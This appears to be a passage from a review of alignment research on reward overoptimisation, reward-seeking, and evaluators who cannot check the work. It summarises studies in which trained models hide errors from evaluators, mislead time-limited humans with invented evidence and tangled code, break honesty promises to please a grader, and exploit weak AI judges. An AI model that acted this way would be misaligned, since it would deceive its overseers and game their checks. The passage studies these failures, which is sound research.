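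DPO also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold reward and found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. The decline in win rate is more certain than the shape of the curve, because a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Correcting for length during training did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

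### How much optimisation the labels can support

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a clean rule for the effect of more labels, which the 2022 experiment had not produced. The best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence.

In this argument, answer quality is drawn at random from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they can at most identify the best of 2M, and the expected best of n normal draws grows like √(2 log n). A KL limit of K restricts the gain to √(2K) standard deviations, however good the information is. The smaller of these two limits applies, so K should grow with log M, and ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by only about 2.3 nats.

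Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, choosing from as many as 8,192 answers per prompt. As the number of labels, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward for the smallest reward model, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. This 500-fold increase in labels raises √log M by only 40%. The pattern held when the researchers drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of them.

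The theory limits the gain but doesn't explain why it should turn into a loss. With a reward that made the best possible use of the labels, the gain would level off. The experiments also reweighted or selected existing answers instead of training a policy, and they used no human labels.

### Errors with heavy tails

One possible cause of the decline is that a few answers get scores that are far too high. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this case. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops working well once people aim for it. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, so extreme values are rare but not negligible.

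Their theorem about selection assumes that error and true quality are independent, that quality has a finite average, and that the error has a regular kind of heavy tail, in which a huge sum of two errors almost always comes from one huge error. It also assumes that extreme quality is rarer than equally extreme error, by a factor that grows faster than the cut-off used for selection. Under these assumptions, if a developer keeps only answers whose reward exceeds a cut-off and keeps raising that cut-off, the average quality of those answers approaches the average of all answers, because almost all rewards above a very high cut-off are that high because of error. If the error is instead normally distributed and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected answers grows without bound.

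A second theorem concerns the KL penalty and doesn't require independence. If the reward has a heavy tail and a finite average under the reference policy, then for any average reward, however high, some policy achieves it while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. If true quality has a light tail, its average barely changes under such a policy.

Suppose rewards are heavy-tailed, and the chance that an answer's reward exceeds t is 1/t³. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average reward by about 15 points, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only 0.15 nats. If it instead produces rewards above a million once in 100,000 answers, the average rises by the same 15 points with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. With a light tail, where the chance is e^(−t),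 producing rewards above 1,000 in 1% of answers would raise the average by 10 points, with a divergence of about 10 nats.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences that maximised one model's score. The best sequence they found had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. They could not search every sequence, but the results suggest that heavy tails are not the usual explanation for overoptimisation.

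### Errors that depend on the answer

Kwa and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent. In one of their examples, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward is exact except for answers within one standard deviation of the average, where it has a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Answers with a reward above 1 have an average quality of 0.74. This falls to 0.57 with a cut-off of 2 and 0.34 with a cut-off of 3, because most answers with such high rewards are middling ones with large positive errors. Average quality rises and then falls as the cut-off increases, even though neither quality nor error has a heavy tail and the reward is correct on average at every level of quality.

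A reward model is also likely to be least accurate on answers unlike those in its training data. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to this. Wang and colleagues likewise say that strong optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered.

A low test error does not guarantee a good policy. Test error is averaged over the answers in the test set, while the policy's quality is averaged over the answers it gives after training. Suppose a reward model scores almost every answer correctly, but gives one terrible answer 10 points more than the rest, which all score about the same. If the reference policy gives that answer once in 1,000 times, only 0.2% of random test pairs contain it, so the reward model can be right on 99.8% of them. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 1, training multiplies the answer's odds by e^10, or about 22,000,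 and the policy then gives it 96% of the time.

An even rarer mistake could be missing from the test set. An answer with a probability of one in 22,000 would appear less than once, on average, in a test set of 10,000 pairs. The same training would still raise its probability to about 50%.

If training cannot multiply any answer's probability by more than some number C, the evaluator's average error under the new policy is at most C times its average error under the old one. For KL-penalised training, C can be as large as e raised to β times the range of the rewards, where a larger β means a weaker penalty, so this guarantee is often worthless. For best-of-n sampling, C is at most n. For example, if the old policy gives a terrible answer 0.1% of the time, choosing the best of 64 would give that answer only about 6% of the time, even if the evaluator scores it highest.

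### When a KL limit helps

A KL limit helps when the reward is roughly accurate near the reference policy and less accurate further away. Stopping near the peak of the overoptimisation curve then keeps most of the gain. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. For a given KL, policies trained with the penalty had no higher gold reward than policies trained without it, although the researchers warn that this could depend heavily on the training settings. To know where to stop, a developer still needs some measure of true quality besides the reward model.

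A cap on KL divergence limits the average change in log-probability, so it can allow a very large change to the probability of a rare answer. Best-of-64 sampling has a KL of 3.2 nats and gives the terrible answer about 6% of the time. Another policy with the same KL could give it 56% of the time. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how strongly different methods optimise.

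The limit also does little about faults that are already common. In the earlier sycophancy example, training raised agreement with false claims from 20% to 65%. That change alone requires a KL divergence of about 0.48 nats, less than a sixth of that from best-of-64 sampling. A limit tight enough to prevent it would also block most useful changes.

Bounding the reward deals with heavy tails because no answer can then earn an enormous score. IPO already does this. But a bound can introduce its own errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent that would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one if its reward were cut off at some level.

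Developers can also train several reward models and average their scores, or use the lowest score for each answer. In the example with equal spreads, averaging four models with independent errors would raise the share of a selected gain that is real from 50% to 80%. If half of the error variance is common to all the models, that share cannot exceed 67%, however many models are averaged. Reward models trained on the same labels are likely to learn the labels' biases. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies of such ensembles, including one by Eisenstein and colleagues, who state in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

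### When the evaluator's approval becomes the aim

So far, the policy has drifted towards features the reward overrates. A capable model could instead learn to work out what its evaluator rewards and do that. These two kinds of model are hard to tell apart while the evaluator stays the same. If the evaluator started to penalise long answers, a model that had learned to write at length would continue until further training changed it, but one that aimed at approval would switch as soon as it learned of the new rule.

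In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) based a test on this difference. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model's outputs. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and the second learned the reverse. The gap between the copies' behaviour shows whose preference the model follows.

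The test had to set the grader's wishes against another party's. In a pilot that described only one party's wishes, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a coding style, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. When the test described both parties' wishes, it correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models had learned to please.

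Højmark and colleagues then tested checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to either keep a promise to be honest or break it to finish the work. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
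|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers during training, though the increase varied by test. Results changed little in comparisons that left out the grader. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

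These results show that a model's beliefs about a grader can change what it does, which is stronger evidence than its written reasoning about graders. They don't show that the released version of o3 behaves this way, and the tests cover coding far more than ordinary conversation. The effect also may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and did not find the effect.

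### Which habits spread during training

It is unclear from these conflicting results why reward-seeking grows in some training runs and not in others. In the exact solution for KL-penalised training, a behaviour's log-odds rise by β times its advantage in reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar equation, borrowed from population genetics, to track behaviours through reinforcement learning. The equation requires measuring, before training, how common a behaviour is and how far its reward exceeds that of the alternatives. After fitting one constant to a single run, the developers predicted the gains in different parts of the reward across 318 runs, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. They could also predict whether a given reward function would increase or reduce a misbehaviour.

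Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework, trait selection decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It is meant to let researchers test arguments about these pressures quantitatively, since most have so far been qualitative. For example, the forum post *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, reward-seeking becomes dominant if training is varied enough, even when it starts out very rare.

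A simplified calculation shows why the variety of training environments could matter. Suppose a run has 1,000 training steps spread evenly over 100 environments, and each step in which a habit earns extra reward adds 0.01 to its log-odds. A trick that works in only one environment is rewarded in 10 steps, which multiply its odds by about 1.1, while a habit that works in every environment is rewarded in all 1,000, which multiply its odds by about 22,000. With only two environments, the narrow trick would be rewarded in 500 steps, and its odds would rise about 150-fold.

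If the hypothesis is right, a common remedy for overoptimisation may favour models that anticipate the grader. Developers often respond to a learned shortcut by adding more varied training situations, in which it fails. This works against a fixed habit such as writing long answers. But as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that correctly anticipates the grader will score well in the new situations too.

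## When human evaluators cannot check the work

Evaluators can be careful, agree on what they want and still choose the worse answer when they have no good way to tell whether the work is right. Some lack time, like a person with three minutes to check a claim about a long article. Some lack information, like a user who reads a program's closing message but can't see which files it changed. Others lack skill, like most people comparing two proofs in advanced mathematics. They judge the part they can see and understand, so training rewards work that looks right to them.

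*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching videos sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so the hand earned approval without grasping anything.

### Approval of what seems to have happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, built a formal model of evaluators who lack information. An AI system acts, and the resulting events have some true quality. The evaluator sees only an observation of those events, such as a log file, and considers what could have produced it. Their approval is an average over the possible explanations:

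approval = sum of (belief in an explanation, given the observation) × (true quality of that explanation)

The evaluator then chooses between two observations according to the Bradley–Terry model, with approval in place of true quality. This evaluator is otherwise ideal, with one stable set of values and no biases, so real evaluators will probably do at least as badly. If the same events always produce the same observation, a reward model trained on unlimited labels learns approval exactly, up to a constant. The best policy under RLHF is then the one with the highest average approval, and the same is true for DPO, which fits the same labels.

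Their main example is an AI agent that installs software. The agent earns 1 point for installing a graphics driver. It can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running programs on graphics chips, which earns 10 more points if it works and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, but hiding a failure loses another point because the evaluator dislikes it. When the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped there (1 point) or failed to install CUDA and hid the error (−5 points). If they consider the two equally likely, their approval is the average, −2.

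Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, for a total of 11 points. The table's last row adds an invented option in which the agent logs the error and then repairs part of the damage.

| What the agent does | Quality after a failure | Approval after a failure | Average quality | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides errors | −5 | −2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Logs errors | −4 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
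| Logs errors and repairs | −3 | −3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Hiding errors has the lowest average quality of the three and the highest average approval, so RLHF selects it. Its average approval stays above the repair's until the evaluator is 67% sure that a silent log conceals a failure, and above plain logging's until they are 83% sure. Once the agent always hides its errors, every silent log conceals a failure, so the evaluator should be 100% sure. They go wrong because they don't know what the policy has learned. Lang and colleagues show that an evaluator who knew the policy and reasoned perfectly would, on average, give it the approval it deserved.

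### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator overestimates an outcome by the amount that approval exceeds quality, and underestimates it by the amount that quality exceeds approval. Lang and colleagues use these two errors to define two ways in which a trained policy can compare badly with the truly best one:

- Deceptive inflation: the evaluator overestimates the trained policy more on average, and its average approval is higher.
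- Overjustification: the evaluator underestimates the trained policy less on average, but its average quality is lower.

Hiding errors is deceptive inflation, which requires a false belief that earns approval but doesn't require the agent to intend that belief. The evaluator overestimates a hidden failure by 3 points, and hidden failures occur half the time, so the average overestimate is 1.5 points, compared with zero for the repair.

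Overjustification can occur when the evaluator is too suspicious. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the repair is unavailable, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The agent should install the driver and stop, which has a quality of 1. But that leaves a silent log, which the evaluator scores at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with full logging averages −2.5 in both quality and approval, and no other option has higher approval. Training with RLHF therefore lowers quality by 3.5 points in exchange for a log that nobody can misread. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

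They prove that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever RLHF picks a policy that isn't truly best and the truly best policy doesn't also maximise approval. The proof rests on an identity:

average approval − average quality = average overestimate − average underestimate

The policy that RLHF picks has higher average approval and lower average quality than the truly best policy, so the difference between approval and quality is larger. That difference equals the average overestimate of quality minus the average underestimate, so it can grow only if the overestimate rises or the underestimate falls. The theorem doesn't limit how large either change may be, and it assumes that the same events always produce the same observation.

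### Working back from approval to quality

A developer who knows what the evaluator believes on seeing each log can sometimes correct the labels, much as a known flip rate allows a correction for random errors. But a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases equally likely, the developer can learn only their average value from the labels, which is 11 points. Values of 1 point for an ordinary success and 21 for a success with errors suppressed would fit the labels as well as the true values do. A developer who adopted them would train the agent to suppress errors, and collecting more labels would not reveal the mistake.

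Lang and colleagues prove that when the developer knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly, the labels determine true quality up to a constant. The only exception is when some change to the quality of different outcomes would average out to zero under those beliefs for every observation. If there is no such change, small mistakes by the developer about the beliefs cause only small mistakes about quality. In four toy cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy, a version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three. The researchers attribute one of those successes to luck, because the labels did not determine the answer.

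Lang and Forré describe an evaluator's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the agent finished the task and whether it hid an error, because people don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. True quality is the sum of each feature's strength times its value to the evaluator. Approval is the same sum, but with the strengths the evaluator believes the features have.

Suppose an evaluator gives 10 points to a log that convinces them the agent finished the task and hid nothing. They give 3 points to a second log that suggests both a finished task and a hidden error, each at half strength. If v is the value of a hidden error, then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × v = 3, so v is −4. The developer has learned how the evaluator values a hidden error, even though the evaluator has never knowingly seen one. No score could have revealed this value if the evaluator had never considered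 that an error might be hidden.

In general, the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about different observations, taken together, cover all the combinations of features that can occur. The evaluator can be wrong about every log, provided the developer knows how. Lang and Forré's basic theory requires the developer to know four things:

- which features the evaluator cares about;
- how strongly each feature is really present in each behaviour;
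- how strongly the evaluator believes it is present;
- the evaluator's feedback, which the theory treats as numerical scores and not comparisons.

The second requirement brings back much of the original problem. If the feature is the correctness of a proof, the developer may learn exactly how much the evaluator values correctness and still not know which proofs are correct. Lang and Forré hope that large AI models already represent such features internally, and show that a broader set of features can substitute for the evaluator's own if it meets certain conditions. Their suggestion for building such a set from an AI model is preliminary, and they ran no experiments with it.

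Lang and colleagues also mention a more direct remedy, which is to show evaluators the full record some of the time. In the installation example, an evaluator who sees only the logs prefers a hidden failure to a logged one 88% of the time, compared with 27% for an evaluator who sees the full record. If the developer pools both kinds of label, the evaluator must see the full record in 62% of these comparisons before most labels favour the logged failure. The developer could use far fewer full checks by keeping the labels from them separate and giving those labels more weight.

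### An experiment with limited time

The formal model shows what the best policy under RLHF would do, but not whether ordinary training produces that policy. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with people who had too little time to check the work properly.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. A model chose between two answers to each question and wrote an argument for its choice. Participants could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people well over three minutes to read. Groups of three to five people had already established the correct answers without a time limit.

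For the second task, a model wrote Python programs to solve problems from APPS, a collection of difficult programming exercises. Participants had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on test cases of their own. Each exercise had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task. The 35 participants in the first task were native English speakers recruited through the freelance site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. The ten in the second were computer science or electronic engineering students with experience in Python. They earned more for correct verdicts, didn't know which version of a model they were judging, and never saw the same question twice.

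The researchers used Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs, both small models with about 7 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate good answers, then trained it with PPO. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. In a pilot, participants had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

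| Training reward | Change in approval | Participants' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Participants' total error rate also rose, even though a more persuasive model could have lowered it by winning approval for more of its correct answers. After training with the task-specific reward model, participants were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

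Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of participants, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. Participants spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so less effort doesn't explain it either. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for true correctness, it gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This comparison is the best evidence that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

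The models became misleading in several ways. Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, with selective quotations or invented evidence that looked more convincing. Incorrect programs written after training had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so participants relied on their own tests instead of reading the code. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the participant wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the participant's first test.

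The researchers also tested this model with a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The detector did little better than chance, though it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. A detector that catches deliberately trained deception may therefore miss misleading behaviour that training produces by accident.

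### What the result depends on

Approval can rise because a model is right more often or because its wrong answers are more convincing. If c is the share of correct answers, t the approval rate for correct ones and f the approval rate for wrong ones, then

approval = c × t + (1 − c) × f

In an invented example, a model answers half of its questions correctly (c = 0.5), and evaluators approve 80% of its correct answers (t = 0.8) and 40% of its wrong ones (f = 0.4), so they approve 60% overall. Raising f to 0.6 lifts approval to 70%, the same gain as raising c to 0.75. For a 7-billion-parameter model, arguing well for a wrong answer may be much easier than answering many more hard questions correctly. A stronger model might improve at both, so these results don't show which is easier for current systems. But as f approaches t, approval depends less on correctness, and when the two are equal,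 training no longer rewards any model for being right.

A more specific objection to the programming result is that a reward for passing two easy tests directly encourages programs that pass easy tests, so it's unsurprising that the trained model produced them. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because it resembled what participants did. Its correlation with participants' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one participant and another and higher than the 0.49 for true correctness. The Chatbot Arena reward model avoids this objection because it came from ordinary users' preferences, and it increased approval of wrong answers almost as much as the task-specific reward model did.

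The main limitation of the findings is time pressure. Three minutes is short for a long passage, though the researchers point out that people who supply feedback online often spend about a minute. The study didn't vary the time limit or compare participants of different ability, and it collected only verdicts of right or wrong. Participants might have resisted the misleading arguments better if they had had longer to read or had marked individual errors.

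### When experts disagree

More time and training may not be enough for work that has no answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten researchers to judge 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, which a Claude model had written in response to 45 questions. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience in the field. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

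At first, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. If every pair had a right answer and the researchers made independent errors, each would have been right 62% of the time. By the same formula as for random flips, their labels would be worth about one seventeenth as much as error-free ones.

Discussion alone did not make researchers more likely to agree with those outside the conversation. Agreement afterwards was 49%, and it reached 68% only when the researcher reported strong confidence, which happened in fewer than a fifth of judgements. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had judged with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

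That estimate compares the chosen researcher's preference with scores drawn at random from other researchers, who may each have seen only one of the two proposals. A more usual comparison, with people who had scored both, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs. Both figures come from pairs of proposals that someone found easy to tell apart, so they are weak evidence about the typical pair.

The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 32% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, both had found it confusing, or one didn't know of relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work on other models, and an experiment could settle many of these disagreements. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, which an experiment can't settle. The rest concerned how far a proposal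 had to answer the original question, or had other causes.

Some of the disagreement also came from haste. The schedule allowed about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four to discuss it. Experts with a day for each proposal might agree more, but a developer who needs thousands of labels is unlikely to give them that long.

The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the benchmark's labels 60% of the time. The others did about as well as chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The humans also had an advantage in this comparison, because the labels come from people who had discussed the proposals together, while each model judged alone.

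The models struggled partly because they often dwelt on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, though both they and the researchers had been instructed not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, where this mattered less. Models may therefore come closer to experts' preferences without becoming much better at research. They would then be better at predicting what these ten researchers like, which is useful only to the extent that the researchers are right.

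### When checking is easier than doing

Preference training relies on people being able to recognise good work more easily than they can produce it. This difference is clearest in formal mathematics, where a proof may take years to find, but a program can verify every step once someone has written it in a proof-checking language. The program rejects a false step however elegantly the proof is written. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended.

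Programs are harder to check because passing tests, however many, doesn't prove that a program is right. If a faulty program fails on 5% of inputs, three random tests will catch the fault 14% of the time, and 34 will catch it 83% of the time. This calculation assumes that the tests are chosen independently of the faults. Training against evaluators breaks that assumption because it favours programs whose faults lie where evaluators don't look. In Wen and colleagues' study, some programs passed all of the three to five tests that participants wrote for them and were still wrong.

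The remedy depends on what makes checking hard. In the installation example, a complete log would be enough for evaluators to check the work. For the questions about long passages, people with unlimited time had already found the answers, so a developer could get better labels by paying evaluators to spend more time reading.

Checking a research proposal by carrying it out takes much more time and money than writing one. The human-written seed proposals for the TASTE benchmark were budgeted for one or two researchers working for four months, with up to $15,000 of computing a month. Carrying out both proposals in a pair to get a single preference label could take at least eight months of a researcher's work and $120,000 in computing, and a good idea might still fail through bad luck.

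Some research decisions do produce measurable results quickly enough to use. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models plan a series of experiments on a fixed research problem, which a separate coding agent carried out. The score depended on the results, not on anyone's opinion of the plan. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). Its predecessor, Opus 5, had scored near chance on TASTE. The two tests measure different skills, and in TasteVal a model can learn from one experiment before designing the next. But the contrast shows that a model can be poor at predicting experts' opinions of proposals while its close successor beats experts at getting results.

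However, high scores on checkable tasks don't guarantee good work on other tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

When checking an answer takes too much time or effort for people alone, developers can give evaluators AI tools that write test cases, criticise the answer or argue against it. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of such tools had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, the kind evaluators most need help finding.

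## Training strong models with weaker judges

Researchers can study evaluators that are less capable than the model they judge by using a weaker AI model in place of a human judge. They choose a task with known answers, such as a set of mathematics problems, and train a stronger model to win the approval of a judge that doesn't see those answers. They can then track approval and accuracy separately. They can also train another copy of the stronger model on the true answers to find out how much it could have learned from a perfect evaluator.

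### How a judge's verdicts lose their value

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment at Google DeepMind, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Working alone, the judge solved 67% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The judge assessed each answer eight times independently, and the reward was the share of those times it accepted the answer.

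Accuracy on new problems rose to a peak of 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts became less correlated with the truth. The policy had learned to use authoritative language, skip steps and declare some problems flawed. It also added comments written as if they came from someone else in the exchange, such as the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

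In a preliminary run, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and picked the better one, as in most preference labelling. The policy exploited the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time, because the judge's choices depended on more than correctness. The researchers had hoped that showing a correct solution alongside a wrong one would make the error easier to see.

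Persuasion also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematics did. When Kenton and colleagues trained on the true answers, the reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones. The difference was small when they trained on the judge's reward. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could affect a policy's behaviour on many others.

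### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues tested debate as a remedy, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. In this version, one player, Alice, solves the problem, and a second player, Bob, writes a critique of her solution. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. If a share r of the judge's votes goes to Alice, she receives a reward of r and Bob receives 1 − r. One policy plays both roles, with different instructions for each, and learns from both.

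With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when training on the true answers. The critic therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points lost by relying on the judge alone, or about 45%. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling, which is more useful because a developer without the true answers cannot tell when to stop training.

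The two-point gain is less certain than the difference in stability. The researchers did three runs of the judge-only version, four of debate and one of training on true answers. Their statistics treated several answers to the same problem as independent. Debate also took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems.

Bob is rewarded whenever the judge rejects Alice's answer, even if she is right. In early runs his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. If Bob always wins, Alice earns the same reward for right and wrong answers and learns nothing. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think that without some such restriction, debate training will probably teach the critic to exploit the judge. However, a subtle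 error may take more than 150 words to explain.

Even with the limit, Bob became relentlessly adversarial. His standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode them, and by late in training he rarely conceded. Debate can therefore work only if sound objections persuade the judge more often than invented ones, which does not always happen. In a similar study that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues found that the policy's accuracy rose while the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. That study used easier problems and limited how long the policy could reason.

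Kenton and colleagues also weakened their judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, this judge failed sooner than the normal one. A critique slowed the decline, and letting Alice reply to the critique slowed it further, so that her accuracy nearly matched that of debate with the normal judge. But the arguments were too poor for a person to want to rely on these debates. Bob often bluffed and made up quotations, and Alice replied with capital letters and accusations.

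A further experiment suggests that the judge, more than the critic, limits what debate can achieve. Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for correct classifications, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

### The capability gap and the quality of the judge

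Handicapping a judge makes it less accurate and also widens the gap between it and the policy, so an experiment that does this can't show which change causes the harm. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate the two changes by training two small Qwen policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against various judges on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The study used 12 pairs of policy and judge.

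The judge accepted more answers after training in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded acceptance, but no pair's average accuracy rose by more than four percentage points at any stage. The next table shows five pairs. AUC is the chance that the judge, before training, scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column shows the rise in the share of wrong answers the judge accepted, as a percentage of the largest rise possible. For example, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 22% of the larger policy's wrong answers at first and 54% later, a rise of 32 points out of a possible 78, or 41%.

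| Policy size | Judge size | Judge's AUC | Answers accepted | Policy's accuracy | Room for error exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 98% |
| 0.5B | 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 82% |
| 0.5B | 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 37% |
| 1.5B | 3B | 0.81 | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 65% |
| 1.5B | 7B | 0.87 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 41% |

Some of the accepted errors were very simple. In one case the policy worked out every quantity correctly but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

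Accuracy during training made the improvement look larger than it was. With the larger policy and the 3-billion-parameter judge, the accuracy of randomly sampled answers rose by 23 points in 50 steps. When the policy always chose its most probable next word, accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. Training had mostly made the policy more consistent in giving answers it was already likely to give.

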